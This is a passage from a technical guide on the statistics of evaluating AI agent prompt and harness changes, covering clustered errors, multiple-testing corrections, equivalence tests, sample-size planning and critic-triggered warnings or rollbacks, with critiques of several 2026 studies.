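Miller recommends clustered standard errors when tasks are grouped, as they are here by repository. The evaluator subtracts the average difference d̄ from each task's difference d_i and adds up the results within each repository. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these totals squared, divided by the number of tasks N. If differences in the same repository tend to deviate from the average in the same direction, their deviations add up before squaring and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test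 with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one.

When clusters are about equal in size, clustering multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per cluster and ρ is the correlation between differences in the same cluster. If the 500 coding tasks were spread evenly over the 12 repositories, a correlation of just 0.05 would triple the variance and make the confidence interval 1.7 times as wide.

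Kotawala applied this correction to MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The ten best models on one leaderboard form nine neighbouring pairs. The test was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size for four of these pairs without the correction, and for six with it. The 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models is less decisive than it looks on a test with so many questions, because it was concentrated in certain subjects. A correlation of only 0.036 multiplied the variance by 31.

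Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of at least 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. Twelve repositories fall in that range. A sign-flip test that flips all the differences in a repository together does not rely on clustered standard errors, and 12 repositories still provide 4,096 sign patterns.

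### Testing several prompts at once

A developer who tries many useless prompts will eventually find one that looks significant. With 18 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is as high as 60%.

Tank and Nama made 18 comparisons in their skill study, and five were significant at the 5% level. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/18 = 0.0028. Three comparisons passed, all of them Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets, with net gains of 43, 43 and 47 tasks out of 392. The 10-to-2 result did not pass, because its p-value of 0.039 becomes 0.69 after correction.

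Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. On these results, it also keeps three comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. It would add a fourth comparison, MiniMax on spreadsheets with Anthropic's library, which had 62 repairs and 35 regressions (p = 0.008). Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for choosing which prompts to test further, but Bonferroni or Holm is better for a final claim. Each method has to cover every comparison made. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects across all pairs of models by default.

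The Bonferroni correction remains valid even though the three surviving comparisons share one no-skill run, and gains of that size are still very unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the other improvements are individually indistinguishable from noise, as Tank and Nama conclude, but all 18 net effects were positive. If the libraries did nothing, the no-skill run for a given agent and benchmark would score lower than all three library runs about a quarter of the time. It scored lowest in all six pairings of agent and benchmark, which would happen by chance about once in 4,096 (4⁶) times. The libraries therefore probably helped on these benchmarks overall.

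A large study can also have too few tasks per comparison for any correction to be useful. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 software skills on ten tasks each, using four combinations of agent and model. For each skill, they averaged each task's difference over the four combinations and applied an exact sign-flip test to the ten averages. Four skills were significantly helpful and two significantly harmful. A paired t-test and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, identified the same six.

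This agreement doesn't guard against false alarms, because all three tests used the same data. If none of the skills had an effect, we would still expect up to five of the 98 to look significant, and Han and colleagues report no correction. No skill could have passed a Bonferroni correction. Ten differences have 1,024 sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024 = 0.002, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.0005. The best remedy is to run the six skills again on new tasks. One of them, asyncio-patterns, already has some support from repetition, since it lowered the score by 16 to 19 points under all four combinations.

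Checking the results after every batch of tasks and stopping once they are significant makes a false positive more likely, as testing many prompts does, because each check is another chance for one to occur. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of tasks beforehand or by using a stricter test designed for repeated checks.

### No significant difference and no difference

Han and colleagues label the other 92 skills "Ineffective", but explain that they detected no effect with ten tasks, not that the effect is zero. This distinction is easily lost when a test result becomes a pass or fail. NVIDIA's tool has a separate verdict, "INCONCLUSIVE", for comparisons with too little data to detect a loss of the size the user cares about.

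To show that a change makes little difference, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST). The evaluator chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. One test must rule out a loss at least that large, and the other a gain at least that large. Running both tests at the 5% level is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

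Suppose two prompt edits each have a net effect of zero on 200 tasks, and the equivalence margin is 5 points. One edit produces 3 repairs and 3 regressions, which gives a 90% interval of ±2 points, so it passes the equivalence test. The other produces 36 of each, which gives an interval of ±7 points, so it fails. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 for both edits.

The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, found 3 of 15 comparisons equivalent with a margin of 5 points and all 15 with a margin of 10. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale because this is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) uses 10 points for success rates on 40 tasks, and acknowledges that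 its records contain no justification based on deployment costs. For a prompt change, the margin should be based on the value of a solved task and the harm from a broken one.

Choosing the margin after seeing the data makes an equivalence test uninformative, because a wide enough margin always passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin each result would have passed, but it presents these margins as bounds on the possible effect and doesn't claim equivalence.

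A developer who only needs a shorter prompt to be no worse than the old one can run just the test against a loss, which is called a non-inferiority test. With few tasks, this test usually fails, so the developer keeps the old prompt. A one-sided test for harm would usually find nothing with so little data, and the developer would ship the new prompt.

With enough data, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Llama-3.1 8B with 8-bit attention was clearly worse than the original, but the 90% interval for the loss runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 points, so it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points.

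## How many tasks and how many runs per task

A test can detect a gain only if the gain is large compared with the noise. Adding tasks or running each task more often reduces the noise, but extra runs remove only part of it.

### Two sources of noise

Suppose an evaluator draws N tasks at random from a large population and runs each one K times in both arms. The estimated per-task effect varies between tasks for two reasons. The true effect, q_i − p_i, is larger on some tasks than on others, and K runs measure it imprecisely. The measurement errors average out to zero on every task, so the two variances add up. The variance of the net effect, as a share of tasks, is therefore

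[Var(q_i − p_i) + mean(p_i(1 − p_i) + q_i(1 − q_i)) / K] / N

The first term is task-sampling noise, which arises because a different sample of tasks would have had different effects. The second is run-to-run noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls them data noise and prediction noise. More tasks reduce both, but more runs per task reduce only the second.

If only these N tasks matter, the first term disappears. The paper's example is a driving test with published questions, where a learner only needs to answer those questions. A company whose agent does the same fifty jobs every night is in a similar position. Most benchmarks are meant to represent a wider set of tasks, so both terms apply.

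In the running example, a new instruction raises the pass probability from 50% to 60% on 30 of 100 tasks and changes nothing on the rest, so the true gain is 3 points. The variance of the per-task effects is 0.3 × 0.1² − 0.03² = 0.0021. The run-to-run variance is 0.3 × (0.25 + 0.24) = 0.147, which is 70 times as large. With one run per arm, the standard error is √(0.1491/100), or 3.9 points, which is larger than the gain.

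### The sample-size formula

If the true gain is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments will find it significant at the 5% level. For 80% of them to do so, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. Kotawala solves this condition for the minimum detectable effect and for the number of tasks. With V for the expression in square brackets above and δ for the true gain,

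- minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(V/N)
- tasks needed: N = 7.85 × V/δ²

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks. The formulas assume a normal distribution, which is accurate enough in practice. For three pairs of models, Kotawala drew 1,000 samples of questions from real results, each of the size given by the formulas, and McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

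For the running example, the formula gives these designs:

| Runs per task in each arm | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 660 | 2,640 |
| 5 | 275 | 2,750 |
| 10 | 147 | 2,940 |
| 16 | 100 | 3,200 |

If the developer cares only about the 100 tasks, 13 runs of each are enough.

For a given total number of runs, using as many different tasks as possible is best, because each new task reduces task-sampling noise, while run-to-run noise depends only on the total number of runs. Repeating tasks is useful mainly because good tasks are scarce and take work to build.

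Repeats don't help at all if an agent always gets the same result on a task with a given prompt. If an instruction fixes nine of such an agent's tasks in 100 and breaks six, a single paired comparison would show nine repairs and six regressions per 100 tasks, as the running example does on average, and the formula again gives 1,300 tasks. All the noise comes from which tasks were sampled, so running 275 tasks five times is no better than running them once. With only one run per task in each arm, an evaluator can't tell this case from the running example.

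For single runs, V is the discordance rate (the share of tasks that change outcome) minus δ², so the required number of tasks follows directly:

| True gain | 5% discordant | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 11,800 | 15,700 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 2,940 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,300 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 460 | 620 | 930 |
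| 10 points | – | 70 | 110 | 150 | 230 |

Few agent benchmarks have enough tasks to detect a 2-point gain with one run per task under each prompt. In Tank and Nama's skill study, the two runs in a pair had different outcomes about one time in five. At that rate, the minimum detectable effect is about 12 points on their 94 document questions and 6 points on their 392 spreadsheet tasks. Their average gain was about 5 points, so most of their comparisons were unsurprisingly not significant, which is little evidence about whether the libraries helped.

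Kotawala warns against calculating the sample size from the variance of a single arm and multiplying the result by one minus the correlation between the arms. This gives about half the required sample, because the variance of a difference includes both arms. For pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 tasks instead of 1,028, which lowers the chance of detecting the difference from 80% to about 51%. Ignoring the pairing makes the sample larger than necessary. Across 40 comparisons of small open models, the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Planning from the discordance rate avoids both errors.

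### Which source is usually larger

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares more than 100,000 pairs of models and finds that run-to-run noise usually exceeds task-sampling noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, the standard error from task sampling is typically less than half the standard error from run-to-run noise. In the paper's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, it is about a sixth. Averaging 36 runs per task there would make the two standard errors equal and reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

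Averaging helps less on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, but the gain is still large. To reach significance, two models must typically differ by 11 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

Temperature affects how much of the noise comes from run-to-run variation and how much from task sampling. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run-to-run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and task-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature can therefore make results look more repeatable while increasing task-sampling noise, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

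These comparisons involve different models or different stages of training. Adding one sentence to a prompt may well have a more uniform effect across tasks, which would strengthen the case for repeats. Adding a skill that supplies a missing procedure could weaken it, by turning some tasks from certain failures into certain successes.

### What existing designs can detect

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times to run each agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The columns show the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they measured between identical runs.

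| True gain | SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

At the median, nine runs per agent can detect a gain of 2 points, but a gain of 1 point takes 36.

This calculation covers only run-to-run noise, so it applies only to whether one agent is better on these 500 tasks. If the task-sampling standard error is again a sixth of the run-to-run standard error, an evaluator would need 12 runs instead of nine to show that a 2-point gain extends to similar tasks. A 1-point gain would then be at the limit of what the benchmark could detect with any number of runs, and only adding tasks would lower that limit.

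A small task set can reveal only large effects. Yang and Xu calculated the minimum detectable effect before testing changes to the text that their robot agent reads. A task had a 26% chance of changing outcome between identical runs, so with 33 tasks the minimum was about 25 points for one run of each task and 14 points for three. The changed prompts gained 18 to 42 points on these tasks, which was large enough to detect with such a small set.

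Yang and Xu used a much looser rule during development. They kept a candidate if it passed at least three more of 72 validation runs and was no less safe. They estimate that a useless candidate would meet that margin 28% of the time. That error rate is acceptable for choosing what to try next, because they based their claims on separate tasks.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reports a larger experiment, with 4,620 runs (231 tasks, four runs per task and five arms). It tested four differences in how a harness assembles the model's input, such as leaving out the model's earlier reasoning. The 95% intervals still extended 2.2 to 2.5 points on either side of each estimate, and none of the four effects was significant. After correction for the four comparisons, the interval for leaving out the reasoning still extended to a loss of 5.1 points.

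### Estimating the noise from a pilot

The simplest pilot runs the same prompt in both arms. The share of tasks whose outcome differs between the arms estimates the run-to-run term with one run per task in each arm. This pilot can't measure task-sampling noise, because without a prompt change there is no effect to vary from task to task.

When there is no pilot, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* suggests the pass rate times one minus the pass rate as a rough value of V. For DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, which passed 34.4% of tasks, this gives 0.226, close to the 0.225 implied by the measured variation between runs. The rule works less well for Devstral-2 in a minimal harness. It passed 63.5% of tasks, so the rule gives 0.232, but the variation between runs implies only about 0.12. Planning with the rule could therefore lead to running about twice as many tasks as needed.

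A better pilot includes both prompts, with at least two runs of each task per arm. The calculation has two steps:

1. For each task and arm, multiply the observed pass rate by one minus itself and by K/(K − 1). Add the two arms and average over the tasks. This is the run-to-run term, R.
2. Calculate the variance of the per-task differences in pass rate and subtract R/K. This is the task-sampling term.

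The subtraction matters because chance makes measured effects differ between tasks even if the true effects are all the same. In the paper's test with five runs per question, omitting the subtraction caused an error of about 70% in the task-sampling term, even with 2,000 questions.

The 20-task skill comparison in the previous section can serve as a pilot. The run-to-run term, R, is 0.035, and the variance of the differences is 0.137. Subtracting 0.035/5 from that variance leaves a task-sampling term of 0.130, nearly four times R. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 520 tasks with one run per arm, or 430 tasks with five. The second design uses 90 fewer tasks but requires 4,300 runs instead of 1,040.

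Such a small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the variance, so a sensible plan leaves some margin. One more task that went from never passing to always passing would raise the variance considerably. In the paper's tests, the typical error of the variance estimates was below 25% with 100 tasks and below 13% with 400, and it was largest for task-sampling noise.

Estimating noise from a few total scores is much less accurate than estimating it from the spread between runs of the same task. For 100 tasks run five times each, the paper finds that the estimate from the five totals has 500 times the variance of the within-task estimate. Each standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' table comes from ten totals. If ten totals have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7 points, and detecting a 2-point gain could take from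 5 to 30 runs.

An evaluator should set δ to the smallest gain that would justify the prompt change, not to the gain observed in the pilot. The pilot's gain is too noisy, and it tends to be inflated because developers usually continue with prompts that happened to do well. A study can be too small even if its result is significant. Kotawala's comparison with a p-value of 0.049 used only half the questions needed to reliably detect a gap of the size it observed. If that were the true gap, an identical study would find it significant only about half the time.

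### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking the results along the way and stopping once they are significant saves money on agent runs, but it makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a developer tests an instruction that has no effect, checks the results after each 10% of the tasks, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. The chance of a false alarm is then about 19% instead of 5%. Adding tasks because a result narrowly missed significance raises that chance for the same reason. Early stopping also exaggerates the gain, since the developer tends to stop when chance has inflated it.

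If the developer plans a few checks in advance, they can divide the 5% among those checks, for example by using a threshold of 0.025 at each of two checks. To check as often as they like, the developer needs an anytime-valid test.

One way to understand such a test is as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether each new discordant pair will be a repair or a regression. If the prompt change does nothing, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every task and declare an effect if the total reaches $20. Under one simple betting scheme, the gambler's money after n discordant pairs with c repairs is

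2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × number of ways to choose c of the n pairs)

Ten repairs and two regressions give 4,096/(13 × 66), or $4.77. That is well short of the $20 needed, although the ordinary exact test gives a p-value of 0.039. Fourteen repairs and two regressions give $32, which is enough.

When Kotawala applied a test that allows stopping at any time to the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, the required sample grew by a factor of 2.15. One difference with an ordinary p-value of 0.00006 did not pass. In individual cases, the test can still need fewer questions than a fixed-size test. In simulations with a true difference of 2.4 points, it stopped after roughly 1,000 to 5,000 questions, compared with 2,362 for a fixed-size test. The tasks should run in random order, because otherwise an early stop might cover only the first few repositories.

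### Choosing tasks and scoring partial success

In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) tries to make frequent comparisons affordable by selecting tasks that are informative even when run once. The method uses published results on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks. The results cover 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort, usually with four runs per task.

For each task, Conn repeatedly picked one of each combination's four runs at random and measured how well the task's scores correlated with the combinations' scores on the full benchmark. Tasks ranked highly if the correlation stayed high even in unlucky draws. Conn then went down the ranking and took each task that fit the remaining budget.

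Conn also replaced pass or fail with the share of tests for the new behaviour that the agent's code passes, so a nearly complete solution scores higher than an attempt that achieved nothing. With this score, 22 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 in all but the worst 5% of draws, compared with only 11 under pass or fail. However, tests overlap and differ in difficulty, and a higher score may not mean that the agent completes more tasks.

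As a demonstration, Conn chose two models that differ by 20.3 points on the full benchmark. Conn projected that nine tasks, run once per model, would show a significant difference for $113, compared with $3,064 for the published runs of both models. But the projected p-value is 0.047, so a nine-task experiment would reach significance only about half the time. The 20.3-point gap is also far larger than most prompt changes produce. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 16 times as many equally informative tasks, or roughly 150, which is more than the benchmark contains.

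Conn then used eight tasks to revise the skills and instructions of a coding agent, over 13 evaluations costing $27.86 in total. Some revisions also fixed bugs in the agent's software. Between the first and last versions, the score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, and the cost of an evaluation fell from $4.18 to $1.75.

The evidence for a lower cost is convincing for these tasks, because cost fell on all eight (p = 0.008). The evidence for a higher score is much weaker (p = 0.33). With a standard error of 5.9 points, the minimum detectable effect is about 17 points, and the interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 18. Conn argues that developers can't demand statistical significance for every edit, and may keep one that fixes a known fault if testing shows no material harm. That is reasonable, but eight tasks can't rule out a substantial loss in score.

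The standard error is uncertain because Conn borrowed it from published runs in a different harness at a higher reasoning effort. In those runs, the agent scored −0.5% on these tasks without skills (the scoring formula can go below zero), but it scored 20.4% in Conn's harness. An unchanged repeat scored 14.8%, a drop almost as large as the gain from all the revisions.

### Borrowing noise estimates and skipping settled tasks

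In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also borrowed noise estimates, but from the same agent and benchmark. They ran each baseline three times and assumed that a changed agent run only once would be equally noisy. When they repeated nine changed arms to check this, eight showed no distinguishable increase in noise. This check is weak if each arm had only a few runs. With three runs on each side, a standard test at the 5% level detects an increase only if the changed arm's sample variance is at least 19 times the baseline's. Borrowing a noise estimate also supplies only an error bar and doesn't reduce the noise.

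A developer can also save runs by concentrating on tasks with uncertain outcomes. In the running example, a developer who knew which 30 tasks were uncertain could run only those tasks, 13 times each per arm, which would take 780 runs instead of 2,600. The developer should identify the uncertain tasks from separate baseline runs to avoid regression to the mean.

Whether it is safe to skip the other tasks depends on the change. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, two modified agents solved seven of the 83 tasks that the baseline agent had never solved, in 10 of 664 runs, so skipping those 83 would have lost little. But in Zhang and Long's data, adding a skill improved results in 402 of the 921 cases where agents had failed every run without it, so skipping those cases would have hidden much of the benefit. Tasks that always pass matter too, since a new prompt can break them.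 Running each settled task once per arm is a safeguard that takes few runs.

### A gain that did not hold across repositories

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* also records three attempts to improve its small coding agent. The first changed the prompt, the second changed how the agent edits files, and the third added a step by a second agent. All three show how well an early lead predicts a later result.

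Each attempt began by screening several variants on 48 tasks, with two runs per task. The best variant was then compared with the baseline on new tasks, with four runs per task. To pass, it had to gain at least 3.45 points, with a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025 in a test that clustered tasks by repository. It also had to meet other conditions, such as gains in at least three repositories.

| Attempt | Lead in the screen | Gain on new tasks | One-sided p-value |
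|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | +6.2 points | −0.35 points | 0.60 |
| File editing | +1.0 points | −0.39 points | 0.60 |
| Second agent | +5.2 points | +4.10 points | 0.04 |

The screens were too noisy to rank the variants. Run-to-run noise alone gave the difference between two arms a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If five variants were all as good as the baseline, the highest-scoring one would still beat it by 2.4 points on average. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 point would take about 830 runs per arm. The screens used 96, and the follow-up tests also used fewer than 830.

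The third attempt came closest to success. On 128 new tasks, the modified agent passed 118 of 512 runs and the baseline passed 97. The modified agent did better on 24 tasks, worse on 11 and the same on 93. The gain was 2.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise, so it would probably appear again if both agents repeated the same tasks.

It is less clear whether the gain would appear in other repositories. Three of the 19 repositories, with 27 of the 128 tasks, contributed most of the net gain. Treating repositories as clusters raises the standard error from 1.4 points to about 2.1, and the p-value of 0.04 misses the threshold set in advance. The result is "not confirmed", but the change may still help. The paper's estimate before the test was that it would detect a true gain of 3.45 points only about half the time.

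Running the same tasks again would not settle the question, because even unlimited repeats would reduce the clustered standard error only to about 1.5 points. The remaining error comes from differences between repositories, so a better test needs new ones, and few remained. The experiments had already used 479 of the 579 suitable tasks, and 68 of the other 100 came from a single repository.

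## Warnings and corrections given during a run

Some harnesses intervene only when an agent seems to be going wrong, by adding a warning or undoing its last action. These interventions can save a failing run, but they can also cause a failure in one that would have succeeded, so whether they help overall depends partly on how often the agent fails without them.

### Recovery rate, disruption rate and break-even point

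The recovery rate r is the share of baseline failures that turn into repairs. The disruption rate d is the share of baseline successes that turn into regressions. If the agent fails a share f of the N tasks in the baseline arm, then

- repairs: c = f × r × N
- regressions: b = (1 − f) × d × N
- net effect, as a share of tasks: f × r − (1 − f) × d

The net effect is zero when f × r = (1 − f) × d. Solving for f gives the break-even failure rate:

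f* = d / (r + d)

Suppose a warning turns 20% of failures into successes and 10% of successes into failures, so the break-even failure rate f* is 33%. If the agent fails 60% of its tasks, the warning gains 12 percentage points and loses 4. If the agent fails only 20%, the same warning gains 4 points and loses 8.

A very reliable agent has almost nothing to gain from warnings and corrections. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) derive the same trade-off for robot arms that retrace their movements when a predictor expects failure. On one set of tasks, the robot succeeded 124 times for every failure. Turning 1% of those successes into failures would lose more runs than repairing every failure could gain.

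### The Intervention Paradox

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows that an accurate failure predictor can make an agent much worse. The predictor, or critic, is a small language model trained on 7,636 steps from agent runs, each labeled with whether the run eventually passed. On held-out tasks it had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it rated a step from a failed run as riskier than a step from a successful run 94% of the time.

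The critic checked each action as the agent worked. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness intervened. In the warning condition, the action went ahead and the harness told the agent that the critic predicted failure and that it should reconsider. In the rollback condition, the harness undid the action and let the agent try again. Only the warning is purely a prompt-level intervention. The harness could intervene up to three times per run, and the agent had 15 actions.

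Vasudev and colleagues tested both conditions with the critic's raw scores and with scores rescaled to match observed failure rates more closely. They ran these four variants with three models on 100 HotPotQA questions (looking up and combining facts), 30 GAIA tasks (general assistant work) and 202 ALFWorld tasks (household chores in a text simulation). Most results are averages over three runs per task.

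| Benchmark | Model | Baseline pass rate | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 points | −7.3 points |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
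| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The large losses with MiniMax are far larger than chance would explain. The gains on ALFWorld are much less certain. The largest, 2.8 points, has a one-sided p-value of 0.014. If that is the uncorrected value, a Bonferroni correction for the four variants raises it to 0.056. The paper's statement that no variant did harm on ALFWorld is too strong, since three of the twelve results are slightly below the baseline.

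Vasudev and colleagues attribute every regression on HotPotQA to a correction in the agent's first two steps, on a question it would otherwise have answered immediately. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent knew the answer, Laurie Metcalf, but started searching after a correction. The search triggered more corrections, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer on 3.3% of HotPotQA runs in the baseline arm and on 46.1% with corrections.

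A more detailed warning didn't reliably help. When the agent's own model explained what might be wrong, Qwen's pass rate rose from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0%, still below its baseline. MiniMax's pass rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### Why predicting failure is not enough

AUROC measures how well a predictor ranks steps, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the predictor raises at a given threshold. In one pass through HotPotQA, Qwen answered 58 of the 100 questions correctly without corrections, yet the harness intervened at least three times on 78. At least 36 of those 78 were questions Qwen had answered correctly without corrections.

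The critic's timing also added little. Qwen passed 51% of tasks when the critic chose which steps to roll back, and 49% when the same number of rollbacks happened at random steps. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance on 100 questions. Raising or lowering the critic's threshold never brought the pass rate back to the 57% baseline.

Even a perfect forecast of failure describes only what happens if the agent continues alone, not whether intervening would help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point and then tried continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases, and quitting was best in the 48% where the expert couldn't save the run either.

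They then kept the same inputs and type of model but trained the predictor on how well the handover turned out instead of on whether the agent failed. The average loss from choosing a worse option fell from 0.51 to 0.09, where a success is worth about 1. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the outcomes of all the options handed over less often than a failure-based rule (35% of runs against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The problem with failure scores also applies to warnings, but these gains don't, because a handover brings in a stronger model.

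### What the break-even formula can predict

Vasudev and colleagues report that their formula correctly predicts whether corrections help or harm in all their experiments. This result is guaranteed when f, r and d all come from the same runs, because f × r is then c/N by definition and (1 − f) × d is b/N, so "f is above f*" means the same as "c is greater than b". The formula makes a real prediction only when the developer takes r and d from one set of tasks and applies them to another, which works only if both rates stay about the same.

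Chance flips keep r and d above zero even when the two arms are identical. In the 100-task example, an agent fails 45 tasks on average, and a rerun with the same prompt produces an average of 7.5 repairs and 7.5 regressions. That gives r = 7.5/45 = 17% and d = 7.5/55 = 14%, so f* is 45%, the same as the failure rate f. f* equals f whenever there are as many repairs as regressions. The break-even point of a useless correction therefore varies with the benchmark's failure rate.

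Applying the rates to another benchmark can then predict a gain that isn't real. If the developer uses 17% and 14% for a harder benchmark where the agent fails 80% of tasks, the formula predicts a gain of about 11 points even though the correction does nothing.

The study's data show how much of its turnover could be chance. Vasudev and colleagues calculate the gain from a perfect critic that allows rollbacks only on runs that would fail. This gain gives the number of repairs. They also calculate the gain from running the agent twice and keeping the better result. If both runs use the baseline prompt, as the description suggests, this second gain equals the number of repairs expected from rerunning the agent unchanged.

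| Model on HotPotQA | Repairs with rollback | Regressions with rollback | Repairs expected from a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7% of tasks | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0% | 29.5% | 11.0% |

A plain rerun would produce as many regressions as repairs, so for Qwen and GLM, chance could account for all those in the table. The rerun figures are rough, and another analysis in the paper puts them at 5 to 6% for these two models, but that wouldn't change this conclusion much. For MiniMax, however, rollback broke almost three times as many tasks as a rerun would, and repaired fewer.

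Vasudev and colleagues also tested the warning condition without the warning text. As they describe it, this silent version carries out the agent's action and adds nothing, so it should behave like the baseline. Qwen passed 57.0% of HotPotQA tasks in the baseline, 52.0% with the silent version and 49.7% with the warning. So 5 of the 7.3 percentage points lost with the warning were also lost without its text.

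The paper's evidence that each agent has its own typical r and d is also hard to use. Its combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA show 58 repairs and 13 regressions for GLM in 323 pairs, which would be a gain of 14 points, but GLM gained nothing on either benchmark. Elsewhere the paper describes the same recovery rates as rates per intervention. That may explain the mismatch, but rates per intervention can't be used in the formula.

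### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend that developers run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without corrections, before turning corrections on. Their own pilot used 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen. The agent failed 89% of the time, and they estimated r ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%, which put f* at about 82%. Because the failure rate was above f*, they predicted a gain, and the full evaluation showed one.

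The reported percentages fit 150 pairs of runs, in which the baseline passed 16 times. With corrections, 9 of those 16 successes became failures (the reported 56%), and 16 of the 134 failures became successes. Even if the 16 successes were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. They may not be independent, because with three runs per task they could come from as few as six tasks. Chance would also produce a high d on such hard tasks. If an agent passes a task 30% of the time, 70% of its successes will turn into failures on a rerun.

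The pilot's split of 16 repairs to 9 regressions has a p-value of 0.23 in McNemar's exact test, so the pilot couldn't show that corrections helped. Its minimum detectable effect was about 9 points at best, which is small enough to catch a severe drop like MiniMax's but too large to confirm a gain of two or three points. Vasudev and colleagues see catching such drops as the main use of a pilot.

The pilot's rates also did not hold on the full set of 202 tasks, where Qwen failed 94.2% of the time. With r = 12% and d = 56%, the formula predicts a gain of 8 percentage points. Rollback gained 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on the critic's scores, so the prediction had the right sign but was at least about four times too large. At most 7.9% of runs with rollback passed. Even if all of those would have failed without it, the recovery rate would be at most 8.4%, below the pilot's 12%.

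The mix of tasks is one reason such rates change. *AEGIS* (2026) tests a system that hands control of a robot to a stronger policy at selected moments. In a pilot of 56 episodes, the handover rescued 65.9% of the episodes that the weaker policy failed. The rate was lower in the main test of 700 episodes, which the paper attributes to easier tasks in the pilot. In Landeg and Tambe's study, the same settings raised one robot policy's success rate by 7.4 points on long tasks and lowered it by 0.2 points on a set of short ones.

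### Forking a run

An evaluator can measure the effect of a correction given partway through a run more precisely by forking the run than by comparing two complete runs. To fork a run, the evaluator copies the agent's history and the state of its environment at the moment of the correction, then continues once with the correction and once without. The two branches share everything up to that point, so chance events earlier in the run can't cause differences between them.

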